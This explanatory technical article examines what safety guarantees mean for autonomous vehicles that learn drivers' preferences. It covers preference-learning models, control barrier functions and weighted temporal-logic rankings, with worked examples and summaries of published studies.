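# Safety guarantees for autonomous vehicles that learn their users' preferences

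## How cars learn a user's preferences, and what a safety guarantee refers to

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no human input, and it can do so in many ways that are legal and physically possible. It can keep two or three seconds behind the car ahead, brake early or late, and overtake a lorry or stay behind it. Personalisation means adjusting this driving behaviour to one user's preferences. Current cars mostly offer it as a short menu of settings. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) lists a choice of following distances in adaptive cruise control (which holds a set speed and slows down for traffic) and modes with names such as "Sport", "Normal" and "Eco". Research systems instead use data about a particular person to estimate their preferences, and some update the estimate during the ride, which engineers call online adaptation.

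Users sometimes prefer driving that is dangerous or illegal. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of drivers who would rather roll slowly past a stop sign than halt. Several research groups therefore combine preference learning with a safety guarantee, a proved statement that certain rules hold under certain assumptions. The rules, written in mathematical form, are called the specification. The thing proved to obey the specification varies a good deal from one proof to the next.

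### Why developers personalise driving

Drivers correct a system whose driving they dislike, or switch it off. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, by Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), most of them at Porsche, measured how often this happens. In a simulator, 43 regular users of driver assistance drove a winding country road with a function that sets the car's speed from map data. Pressing the accelerator overrode the function, and pressing the brake turned it off until the driver turned it on again. With the ordinary version, drivers had a pedal correction or a manual speed offset active for 55% of the driving time. The adaptive version shifted the speed at each place on the route towards the speed the driver had driven there before. With it, new corrections took up 23% of the time, and mean satisfaction rose from 3.69 to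 4.27 out of 5. Everyone drove the ordinary version first, so practice may account for part of the gain. Several participants preferred the adapted speeds but still gave the adaptive version the lower overall rating, because the car departed from the displayed speed without explanation.

People may prefer a car that drives more defensively than they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 15 people who first drove in a simulator and later came back as passengers. They rode in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four tasks, and overall the preferred style was significantly more defensive than their own. People tended to pick the style they believed to be theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but that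 belief matched their real driving only weakly (0.40).

The sample was small and mostly aged 18 to 24, and the simulator did not move. Preferences also depended on the situation. On one task, the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Later research has not settled the matter, and Schwager and colleagues cite studies on both sides. Still, a developer can't assume that people want a car to drive the way they do.

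### Three sources of preference data

Demonstrations are recordings of the user at the wheel. In *Drive My Way* (2026), Wang, Jiang and colleagues had 30 people each drive 20 scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and trained a driving model to reproduce each person's style. Demonstrations are easy to collect, but Basu and colleagues' result suggests that they can teach the wrong style. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also describes a technical weakness. A recorded trajectory is one driver's response to one sequence of events, and once the car has strayed a little from it, the rest may no longer be feasible. Corrections like those in the Porsche study are also demonstrations, with the advantage that the user is reacting to the car's driving.

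*Drive My Way* also handles instructions, which are spoken or written remarks such as "I'm late for work". A language model translates the remark into target speeds, weights and thresholds for the training reward, and human experts review the result. An instruction in the "aggressive" style raises the preferred speed and reduces the safety margin by loosening the threshold on time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speeds.

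In a pairwise comparison the user sees two behaviours and picks the better one. This takes no driving skill and no vocabulary. The answers are noisy, however, since people hesitate between similar rides and sometimes contradict themselves. The usual way to handle the noise is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each behaviour a utility $U$, a number for how much the user likes it, and turns the difference between two utilities into a probability of choice:

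$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{U_A}}{e^{U_A}+e^{U_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_A-U_B)}}$$

Equal utilities give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this formula with a utility made up of three costs: lost speed, motion sickness and harsh acceleration. Each cost has a weight, which the software has to learn. In an invented example, ride A has costs of 2, 4 and 3, and ride B has costs of 5, 2 and 1. For a passenger who cares most about speed, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, ride A has a utility of −2.6 and ride B of −3.6, so the probability of picking A is 73%. For a passenger with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the difference is reversed and the probability is 27%. If the software sees a passenger pick A, it uses Bayes' rule to multiply the plausibility of each set of weights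 by the probability of that choice under those weights. The first set therefore becomes about 2.7 times more plausible relative to the second than it was before. After a few dozen such answers, the estimate usually narrows.

The formula does not mark any ride as forbidden. A weighted sum can always trade one thing for another, and a large enough gain in speed will outweigh any finite penalty. Mo and colleagues simulated a passenger, "Zoey", who is content until her motion sickness passes a threshold and then reacts very badly. When they made her highly susceptible to sickness, the learned weights let one of four test rides cross the threshold, and her mean emotion score fell from 0.75 to −33. Nobody would accept such a trade if the threshold were the distance to a pedestrian, so designers who want a guarantee keep the rules separate from the utility or build them into how it is computed.

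### From written rules to the ride

Several steps separate a written rule from what a passenger experiences. Someone first writes the rule in mathematical form, often in signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time. Engineers then produce candidate behaviours, which are the manoeuvres or parameter settings that the system may show, rank or choose. The software uses the user's answers to compute a ranking of these candidates or a set of parameters. A controller converts the result into steering, throttle and brake commands, which the vehicle carries out among other road users who act independently. The user feels the outcome and may intervene.

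A proof can cover one of these steps but not the others. Karagulle and colleagues prove that a behaviour that satisfies the rules scores above one that breaks them, whichever positive weights the software learns. This theorem is about how recorded or simulated trajectories are ranked. A car that skids while following the top-ranked trajectory may well break the rules, but that would not make the theorem false.

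The last step is the handover from the vehicle to the user, where a guarantee about the controller ends. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with ordinary driver assistance. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5% of those cases, the smallest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average low point came about 1.2 seconds after the handover. This doesn't show that the drivers made things worse, since the gap was already shrinking and braking takes time. But the data suggest that the safety margin is often still shrinking when the driver takes over and the guarantee no longer applies.

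So the bare statement that a system comes with a safety guarantee says little until four questions have answers:

1. What object does the guarantee cover? It may be a ranking, a parameter setting, a controller acting on a mathematical model, or a car on a road.
2. Under which assumptions? Most proofs need an accurate model of the vehicle, good sensor data and some limit on what other drivers do.
3. With what probability, and over what time? A bound for one control step differs greatly from a bound for a year of commuting.
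4. At which moments of the adaptation? A proof may hold for the final, learned setting and fail for the settings that the system tries on the way there. The user rides through those as well.

### Safe sets and control barrier functions

Many proofs about controllers use control barrier functions. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) presents them as the counterpart of stability theory. A stabilising controller drives a system towards a target, while a barrier keeps it from leaving a region. This region, called the safe set, contains every state of the vehicle and its surroundings that counts as safe. A function $h$ of the state describes the set, with $h \geq 0$ inside it and $h < 0$ outside. The safe set is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays there.

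*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) applies this to car following. The state consists of the gap $D$ in metres, the car's own speed $v$ and the speed $v_l$ of the car ahead, both in metres per second. The safety function is

$$h = D - 1.8\,v$$

and it must stay non-negative. This is the rule of thumb "half the speedometer": at 90 km/h, or 25 m/s, the gap must be at least 45 metres.

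Reacting only when $h$ reaches zero would be too late, because a car that is still closing in at that point leaves the safe set a moment afterwards. The method therefore limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \geq -\kappa h \quad \text{with } \kappa > 0$$

Far from the boundary $h$ may drop quickly, and on the boundary it may not drop at all. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, for every state in the safe set, the vehicle has at least one possible control input that meets this condition. (The general definition allows other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\kappa h$.) Since the gap changes at the rate $v_l - v$, the condition comes down to a ceiling on the car's own acceleration $a$:

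$$a \leq \frac{v_l - v + \kappa\,(D - 1.8\,v)}{1.8}$$

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s, with $\kappa = 0.5$ per second. At a gap of 60 metres, it may accelerate by up to 1.4 m/s². At 50 metres it has to brake by at least 1.4 m/s², and at 45 metres by at least 2.8 m/s².

In practice, a safety filter enforces the condition. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) describes the filter as changing an ordinary controller's command as little as possible. A user's preferences can shape the ordinary controller or set $\kappa$, where a smaller value means earlier braking. In theory, the condition holds either way.

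The paper version assumes that the brakes can slow the car as hard as the formula requires. If a car doing 25 m/s is 45 metres behind a stationary one, it is on the edge of the safe set, and to stay in the set it would have to brake at 13.9 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage. With real brakes, this $h$ is therefore a valid control barrier function only if something limits how the car ahead can behave. Gacsi and colleagues stress that the method works only if $h$ is valid. The example also shows that a car can break the specification without having the accident it is meant to prevent, since steady braking at about 7 m/s² would stop the car just in time but break the 1.8-second rule almost all the way.

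Model mismatch, the difference between the model in the proof and the real vehicle, also weakens the guarantee, sometimes only slightly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* considers an unknown road gradient. By its formula, the lasting shortfall in $h$ is at most $1.8\,g\,\Delta\theta/\kappa$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\Delta\theta$ is the error in the gradient. If the model omits a 5% slope and $\kappa = 0.5$, the shortfall is at most about 1.8 metres out of 45.

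Safety is harder to guarantee when the car learns while driving. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, considers controllers that estimate unknown quantities such as air drag during the drive. If the estimate is still wrong when the car nears the boundary, the car can cross it, even if the estimate would have become accurate soon after. Kamaldar's design makes the learning depend on how close the boundary is, and the proof covers the whole learning period, provided that the unknown quantities are constant and below a known limit. These quantities are properties of the vehicle and its surroundings, but a system that learns a user's preferences can also reach the boundary before its estimate is accurate.

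### Always, with high probability, or on average

Kamaldar's theorem is an "always" guarantee. It holds from every safe starting state, at every later time, and for every parameter value within the limit. A guarantee this strong requires hard bounds on everything uncertain, including the behavior of other drivers, which has none.

A high-probability guarantee allows a violation with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the risk tolerance. The period that $\varepsilon$ covers matters as much as its size. If each lane change has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, and the lane changes are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 lane changes is 63%. The source of the randomness also matters. It may be the traffic, the sensors or the user's answers, and a bound on one of these does not cover the others.

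Guarantees on average bound an expected value, and their usefulness depends on which quantity is averaged. A mean gap of 45 metres can mean 60 metres on half the trips and 30 metres on the rest. A bound on the expected number of violations is much more useful, because if that number is at most 0.001 per trip, the probability of at least one violation on a trip is also at most 0.001.

Training a car to collect a high average reward provides no safety bound, even if the reward penalizes crashes. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a simulated car this way, with user preferences that can change at any time, and the car completed 57% of its route on average.

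### A personalised system without a guarantee

The system from Mo and colleagues at Cornell University relies on careful engineering rather than a proof of safety. The learned weights change only between rides, and learning can't change the weight on collision risk. A separate supervisor checks the next 1.5 seconds of every plan and replaces the command if it predicts a collision or a departure from the road. Because the check depends on predictions of how other vehicles will move, Mo and colleagues explicitly decline to call it a formal guarantee.

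The car never collided in 2,304 simulated learning rides and 1,188 test rides, each lasting up to a minute. However, on 49 control steps the supervisor found no acceptable command and chose the one that delayed the predicted violation longest. On 106 steps the car exceeded its own motion limits, with a sideways acceleration of up to 11.7 m/s² against a limit of 2.2 m/s². The optimised plans respected these limits, but the commands that replaced them were not required to. Most of the 106 steps occurred when the planner failed to find a solution and a crude fallback took over, and the rest when the supervisor stepped in.

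Zero collisions in 2,304 rides is also limited evidence of safety. Even if the rides are independent samples of the same driving, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of one collision in about 770 rides, or roughly one in 13 hours of driving. When Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment without acceleration in the preference model, there was one collision in the 2,304 learning rides.

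## Learning preferences with traffic rules built into the ranking

Karagulle and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and the Toyota Research Institute, replaced the weighted sum with a score computed from the traffic rules, to keep a gain in speed from outweighing a broken rule. The user's answers adjust the weights in this score. A short proof shows that no answers can rank a trajectory that breaks the rules above one that follows them. It is harder to determine what counts as following the rules and how much a ranking contributes to a safe ride.

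### From a rule to a number

The signals in signal temporal logic (STL) are quantities such as a car's position and speed. The smallest unit of a formula is a predicate, an inequality such as "the gap is at least 10 metres". The words "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and "always", "eventually" and "until" extend them over a stretch of time. A trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it. Its robustness is a number that measures by how much, and it follows from a few rules:

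- For a predicate, robustness is the margin. If the gap must be at least 10 metres, a gap of 16 metres gives 6 and a gap of 9 metres gives −1.
- For "and", it is the smallest value among the parts, because a single broken part breaks the whole. For "or", it is the largest.
- For "always", it is the smallest value over the time steps in question, and for "eventually" the largest.
- "Not" reverses the sign.

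A trajectory satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Logicians call a score with this property sound.

Plain robustness ranks trajectories in the same way for everybody. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, therefore added positive weights, which express how much each part of a formula, or each moment, matters. They assumed that someone already knows the weights. Few car owners could supply them, so Karagulle and colleagues estimate them from pairwise comparisons. In their version, each part's value is multiplied by its weight $w$ before the minimum or maximum:

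$$r(\phi_1 \text{ and } \phi_2) = \min\big(w_1\,r(\phi_1),\; w_2\,r(\phi_2)\big)$$

$$r(\phi_1 \text{ or } \phi_2) = \max\big(w_1\,r(\phi_1),\; w_2\,r(\phi_2)\big)$$

Here $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the parts of the formula and $r$ is the weighted robustness. "Always" and "eventually" work the same way, with one weight per time step, so the weights can also distinguish a car that slows down early from one that slows down late.

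### Why no weights can lift an unsafe trajectory

Positive weights change the size of a robustness value but never its sign. The proof begins with the predicates and works up to the whole formula:

1. A predicate has no weight, so its weighted and plain values are equal.
2. Multiplying by a positive weight leaves positive values positive, negative values negative and zero at zero.
3. The sign of a minimum depends only on the signs of the numbers in it. The minimum is positive if all of them are positive, negative if at least one is negative, and zero otherwise. For a maximum the roles of positive and negative are reversed, and "not" flips the weighted and the plain value alike.
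4. So if the weighted and plain values of every part agree in sign, they also agree for the formula that combines those parts. Repeating this step eventually reaches the complete formula.

A trajectory with positive plain robustness therefore has a positive score under every set of positive weights, and one with negative robustness has a negative score. The user's answers affect only the weights, so they can't change the sign of the score. The weights must be strictly positive, because a weight of zero could let a trajectory that violates a rule tie with one that satisfies it.

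In an invented example, a car must always stay at least 10 metres from the car ahead and never exceed 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). Trajectory A has a minimum gap of 16 metres and a top speed of 12 m/s. Trajectory B has a minimum gap of 13 metres and a top speed of 9 m/s. Trajectory C has a top speed of 8 m/s, but its gap shrinks to 9 metres. The weights in the table are for the gap rule and the speed rule, in that order.

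| Trajectory | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 1 and 3 | Score, weights 0.01 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.06 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 |
| C | −1 | 6 | −1 | −1 | −0.01 |

With equal weights, B ranks first, and tripling the weight on the speed rule puts A ahead. C has the widest speed margin of the three, but it stays last even when the speed rule has 10,000 times the weight of the gap rule, though it then trails B by only 0.04 points. The guarantee fixes the order of safe and unsafe scores but sets no minimum difference between them.

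The weights are also easy to misread. Tripling the weight on the speed rule helped A, although A is the faster of the two safe trajectories. With equal weights, A's narrow speed margin of 2 limited its score. The larger weight raises that margin to 6, while B's score stays at 3 because it depends on the gap margin. Mehdipour and colleagues had avoided this with a formula that multiplies a satisfied part by one minus its share of the total weight, so a trajectory needs a wide margin on an important rule to score well. With weights of 1 and 3, their version puts B ahead of A, by 1.25 to 0.5. Both versions are sound, but a user's high weight on the speed rule means nearly opposite things in the two.

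The software learns the weights by searching for a set that scores the preferred trajectory in each pair higher than the rejected one. If the user preferred a rule-breaking trajectory over a safe one in some pair, no such set exists, so the software looks for weights that reproduce as many of the user's answers as possible. Karagulle and colleagues prove that weights between 0 and 1 are enough, since rescaling them doesn't change the ranking. They tried random sampling, which draws 1,000 sets of weights and keeps the best, and gradient descent, which starts from one set and improves it in small steps.

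### The pilot study

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method on two simulated scenes, one with a car approaching a stop sign and the other with a car approaching a crosswalk while a pedestrian is crossing. At the crosswalk, the car may stop or slow down enough to let the pedestrian pass. For each scene, they simulated 100 trajectories that obey the rules and formed 50 pairs of visibly different trajectories. Eight people per scene, aged 25 to 35 and three-quarters of them men, chose their favourite from each pair. The software learned from 35 of a person's answers and predicted the other 15, and the researchers repeated this for ten random splits.

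They compared the method with a Bradley–Terry model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier. Both baselines used a short summary of each trajectory, consisting of five frequency bands and the plain robustness. The table shows the average accuracy on the answers held back for testing.

| Method | Stop sign | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted robustness, random sampling | 77.0% | 91.4% |
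| Weighted robustness, gradient descent | 72.4% | too slow to finish |
| Bradley–Terry | 75.7% | 88.4% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% |

Building the rules into the score did not reduce accuracy here. The lead over the baselines at the stop sign is too small to mean much, since one answer out of 15 changes accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Participants answered the stop-sign questions twice and sometimes contradicted themselves, and all the methods predicted worse for those who were less consistent. Karagulle and colleagues say that even fifty pairs could be overwhelming, so they later developed a version that chooses its questions adaptively.

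All of those trajectories were safe, so the accuracy figures don't test the safety guarantee. To test it, the researchers simulated 100 trajectories that violate the stop-sign rule and paired each with a safe one. They then trained the three methods on one participant's answers. Weighted robustness ranked the safe trajectory higher in all 100 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model did so in 40% and the support vector machine in 31%, both worse than chance. When the researchers added 50 of the safe–unsafe pairs to the training data and tested on the other 50, the Bradley–Terry model rose to 87% and the support vector machine to 100%.

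The theorem guarantees the method's 100% score, so achieving it confirms that the code matches the mathematics. The baselines' results are more informative. Their input included plain robustness, whose sign alone separates safe from unsafe trajectories, but training only on safe pairs doesn't teach a model that this sign matters. The support vector machine's later 100% is not a guarantee, since 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of almost 6%. It also depended on unsafe examples, which usually have to come from a simulator and, Karagulle and colleagues caution, may not be realistic.

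The additional pairs made no visible difference to weighted robustness. Its training accuracy rose from 92% to 96%, as it would if the method still got four of the 50 original answers wrong and, by construction, got all 50 new ones right.

### The formula defines what is safe

In the stop-sign scene, "safe" means that a trajectory satisfies this formula:

$$\Diamond\Box\,(x - x_{\text{stop}} \geq 0 \,\wedge\, v = 0)\;\wedge\;\Box\,(v \geq 0)$$

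The symbol $\Diamond$ stands for "eventually", $\Box$ for "always" and $\wedge$ for "and", while $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its speed. The formula requires the car to stop on the correct side of the sign and stay there, and never to reverse. It has no term for braking or for other vehicles, so a car can satisfy it even if it brakes so hard that the one behind runs into it. A car that stops properly and then drives on violates the formula, unless the recording ends before the car moves off.

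Even "the correct side" depends on a convention for measuring $x$. The inequality places the car before the sign only if $x$ decreases as the car approaches. The pedestrian formula in the same paper uses the opposite inequality for "before the crosswalk". If a programmer mixed up the two conventions, the theorem would still hold, but it would guarantee that a car stopping beyond the sign ranks above one stopping in front of it.

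The theorem also doesn't help when every candidate breaks a rule. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that has to reach a goal within seven time steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked area in its way. No trajectory satisfies all three conditions, so the weights determine whether the least bad option is to drive through the blocked area or to leave the lane. They designed the weights for this purpose, to be set by someone who has such conflicts in mind. If the weights instead come from a user's answers about safe trajectories, that user has unknowingly influenced which rule the car should break in an emergency.

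The output is only a ranking. No real or simulated vehicle drove according to the learned weights in this study, and Karagulle and colleagues left building a controller from the learned formula to later work.

### Rules with a robustness of zero

Rules that require an exact value cause a different problem. "Speed equals zero" is the same as "$v \geq 0$ and $-v \geq 0$", so its robustness is the smaller of $v$ and $-v$. The robustness is −0.5 for a car rolling at 0.5 m/s and 0 for a car at rest. Because no car can score above zero, and zero times any weight is zero, all the trajectories that stop properly tie, and the software can't learn which of them the user prefers.

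A robustness of zero isn't enough to tell whether a trajectory obeys the rule. At a speed of zero, "$v \geq 0$" is true and its negation "$v < 0$" is false, yet both have a robustness of zero. Karagulle and colleagues write that such formulas are common in driving because of full stops and yes-or-no signals for pedestrians and traffic lights.

The workaround replaces the equation with a signal that equals $+\infty$ when the car is at rest and $-\infty$ when it is moving. Since $+\infty$ is never the smallest number in a minimum, the other parts of the formula determine the ranking among cars that stop. A car that never stops gets $-\infty$. This makes it possible to learn preferences among safe trajectories, but it removes the difference between small and large violations, so a car that creeps past the sign at walking pace scores the same as one that races past it.

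Measured speeds are also rarely exactly zero, so on a real car an engineer would have to choose a tolerance, which would determine how fast a rolling stop can be and still count as a stop.

The printed stop-sign formula seems to need the same repair in a second place. A car at rest meets the condition $v \geq 0$ with a margin of exactly zero, which again caps the score at zero. The study's code presumably handled this, because its scores did distinguish between safe trajectories.

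### Smoothed formulas can hide a violation

Gradient descent adjusts each weight based on how a small change to it would change the score. A minimum depends on a single value, so a small change to most weights has no effect and the search stalls. Developers therefore use smooth approximations in which every value has some effect. Karagulle and colleagues build on *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), whose method can replace a minimum or maximum with a weighted average controlled by a setting $\beta$. When $\beta$ is near zero, the result is close to the ordinary mean, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches the exact minimum or maximum.

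Because the smoothed minimum is an average, it can be positive even when a trajectory breaks a rule. Suppose a car must always keep a certain gap, and its margins at four moments are 2, 2, 2 and −0.1 metres. The true robustness is −0.1, but the smoothed minimum with $\beta = 1$ is +0.46, so the trajectory would count as safe. With $\beta = 10$, the smoothed minimum is −0.1. Errors also occur in the other direction. *TLINet* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a signal that satisfies its rule with a robustness of 0.1 but has a smoothed value of −0.246.

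In the pilot study, $\beta$ was ten billion, which makes the error negligible. But the gradient search had trouble converging, and the remedies Karagulle and colleagues explored included lowering $\beta$, which could weaken soundness.

Developers can avoid the damage by training with the smoothed formula and ranking with the exact one, because the soundness proof applies to any positive weights, however they were found. They can also use approximations that err in only one direction. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) approximates both the minimum and the maximum from below. A positive smoothed value then always means that the trajectory obeys the rules, although some trajectories that obey them get a negative value.

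Some approximations have a known error bound. Log-sum-exp, a common one, exceeds the true maximum of $n$ values by at most $\ln(n)/\beta$, according to *ScanSTL* (2026), which describes software for fast robustness calculations. The method in *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) subtracts this bound from each smoothed maximum, so the result never exceeds the true maximum.

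### Finding the best weights

Random sampling and gradient descent are not guaranteed to find the best weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, for which solvers can prove that a solution is the best possible. Such a program can use yes-or-no choices to express minima and maxima, but it must otherwise be linear. Weights in a formula break that condition because they multiply the values of the subformulas below them, which may contain further weights.

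Logarithms turn these products into sums, since $\log(w \cdot r) = \log w + \log r$. They also preserve order, so the smallest value remains the smallest. But negative numbers have no logarithm, and even a safe trajectory can produce negative values in parts of its formula, so the software prunes the formula before taking logarithms.

For example, a rule might require a signal to lie between 0 and 5 at some moment from step 3 to step 5. If the signal's values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2, the margins are −1, 1 and 2, and the robustness is the largest margin, 2. The margin of −1 can't become the largest under any positive weights, so the software deletes it, leaving only positive values, which have logarithms. For a trajectory that breaks the rule, the software deletes the parts with positive values and uses the absolute values of the rest.

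Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay prove that neither step changes which weights are best. The safety guarantee holds for every set of positive weights, so better weights improve the match with the user's preferences without changing this guarantee.

The researchers tested the method on robot navigation and on Formula 1 data, but did not run a new driving study. A simulated robot had to visit one of two regions and then a third, while avoiding a forbidden area. The researchers made up three sets of answers to five comparisons: an original set, a copy with one answer reversed, and a copy with all five reversed. The formulas learned from these sets led to three different routes.

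For Formula 1, they wrote a formula for a good race, with parts for the starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and the laps completed. They learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and used them to predict the 2025 finishing order. The table shows the percentage of pairs of cars in the correct order, alongside the average for random sampling.

| | Training races, new method | Training races, random sampling | 2025 race, new method | 2025 race, random sampling |
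|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cars that did not start or finish | 92.9% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 82.5% |
| With those cars | 85.3% | 81.2% | 85.3% | 78.8% |

The new method fitted the past races better but improved only one of the two predictions. When the researchers left lap times out of the formula and included all the cars, the new method's accuracy rose to 90% on the training races but fell to 65% on the 2025 race. The solver was also limited to four hours, so the best solution it found may not be optimal.

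The group's project page, *Safe Preference Learning*, describes the 2025 method as ensuring that autonomous vehicles follow traffic rules. Applied to traffic rules, the mathematics would still be a statement about rankings. But the experiments included neither traffic rules nor passengers, so the evidence about people's driving preferences still comes from earlier studies.

### Preferences that no weights can express

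Finding the best weights is of limited use if none of the available weights match the user's taste. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, the group's most recent paper on the method, examine when that happens. One of their examples has two rules joined by "and", and four safe trajectories with margins of 8 and 1/8, 2 and 1/2, 1/2 and 2, and 1/8 and 8. There are 24 ways to rank four trajectories, and by their count the weights can produce only 7 of them. (The correct number appears to be 6. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, and as it increases, the ranking changes at five points.)

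Each of these rankings puts one of the two lopsided trajectories last. A user who prefers both lopsided trajectories to a compromise will therefore never get the ranking they want, however many questions they answer.

The way an engineer writes the formula also affects which rankings the weights can produce. Writing the same pair of rules twice with "or" in between leaves the meaning unchanged, but the formula then has six weights, which can produce all 24 rankings. Writing the pair twice with "and" in between adds just as many weights but no new rankings.

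This is harder to establish for longer formulas. The test could not confirm that the robot-navigation formula can put 12 similar routes in every possible order. It can do so for at least 45 signals if they are different enough, though those signals may not be routes a real robot could follow.

In the pilot study, the weights from random sampling got about 19% of the training answers wrong at the stop sign. Inconsistent answers are probably the main cause, since the baselines, which use a different kind of score, did about as badly. But some participants may also have had preferences that the stop-sign formula can't represent.

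## Learning preferences online by asking questions in a driving simulator

In the pilot study, people answered fifty questions per scene from a fixed list, including some whose answers the software could probably have predicted. *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that chooses each question based on the earlier answers. Its participants answered at most twelve questions before the software settled on its weights. The score still comes from the traffic rules, but the procedure's safety comes mainly from the researchers making sure that every trajectory obeyed the rules before anyone answered a question.

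### How the algorithm works

1. The software draws a finite sample of weightings at random. A weighting is a complete set of positive weights for the formula. It then computes the score of every trajectory under every weighting.
2. It gives each weighting the same probability, since it knows nothing about the user yet.
3. Among the pairs of trajectories that the user has not yet compared, it finds the one with the highest expected information gain and shows both trajectories.
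4. The user picks one, and the software updates the probability of every weighting by Bayes' rule.
5. It returns to step 3 until one weighting reaches a confidence threshold (99% in the study), the user has answered the maximum number of questions, or no pairs are left. The result is the most probable weighting.

Seventeen trajectories make 136 possible pairs. The software computes all the scores in advance, so it only has to look them up between questions, even if the formula is complicated.

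Step 4 uses the Bradley–Terry model, with the weighted robustness as the utility. In the earlier invented example, trajectory A scored 2 and trajectory B scored 3 with weights of 1 and 1, while A scored 6 and B scored 3 with weights of 1 and 3. A user with the first weighting would pick A with a probability of 27%, and a user with the second would pick it with a probability of 95%. If the two weightings are equally probable at first and the user picks A, the probability of the second rises to 78%.

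In this model, the size of the weights affects how decisive the user seems, even when it doesn't change the ranking of trajectories. Weights of 0.1 and 0.3 rank all trajectories as weights of 1 and 3 do, but they shrink the score difference between A and B from 3 to 0.3, and the probability of picking A falls from 95% to 57%. Karagulle and colleagues therefore scale up the outermost weights in the formula until even the closest pair of trajectories differs in score by a chosen amount. They set this amount with a number $u$, the highest probability that any weighting may assign to its less likely answer. In the human study $u$ was 0.36, so every weighting assigned its more likely answer a probability of at least 64%, which requires a score difference of at least 0.58.

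### Questions that are informative and easy to answer

Information gain is the expected drop in the software's uncertainty about the weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed that it equals the software's uncertainty about the user's next answer minus the user's own uncertainty when giving it. The user's uncertainty is averaged over the users who are still possible given what the software has learned.

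Suppose two weightings are equally probable and uncertainty is measured in bits, with a fair coin toss having 1 bit. If both weightings predict a 50–50 choice, the software can't predict the answer, but the user is equally unsure, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0. If both predict that the user will pick A with a probability of 95%, the question is easy for the user, but the answer doesn't help distinguish the weightings, and the gain is again 0. If one weighting predicts A with a probability of 95% and the other with 5%, the software has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer, but either kind of user would answer confidently, with only 0.29 bits of uncertainty. The gain is then 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits.

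An older criterion, called volume removal, is based only on the software's uncertainty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking about two identical trajectories is optimal under this criterion, although the answer reveals nothing. The criterion can also favour nearly identical pairs. In their example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate asks about 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

The Cornell system described earlier selects its pairs by this older criterion, and Mo and colleagues exclude pairs of rides whose costs are nearly equal. Their simulated passengers don't have to answer hard questions, because the software infers the preference from an emotion score, but it still learns little from rides that are nearly tied.

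The software chooses questions greedily, meaning that it looks for the best next question without planning the whole questionnaire. Bıyık and colleagues derived a bound on how much information this can lose. Karagulle and colleagues, however, argue that such guarantees hold when people answer without error but do not apply to their own method when answers are noisy, unless the software is allowed to repeat questions. A poor choice of questions would lengthen the questionnaire or leave the weights less accurate, but it would not make any of the trajectories less safe.

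### Why the questions can't introduce an unsafe trajectory

Professional racing drivers recorded the trajectories in a driving simulator, 17 for each of two scenes. In one scene, a car approaches a stop sign while a pedestrian is crossing, and in the other, it overtakes on a highway. The researchers gave the drivers simple cues such as "aggressive" or "cautious" and left the rest to their expertise. All the trajectories satisfied the formula for their scene.

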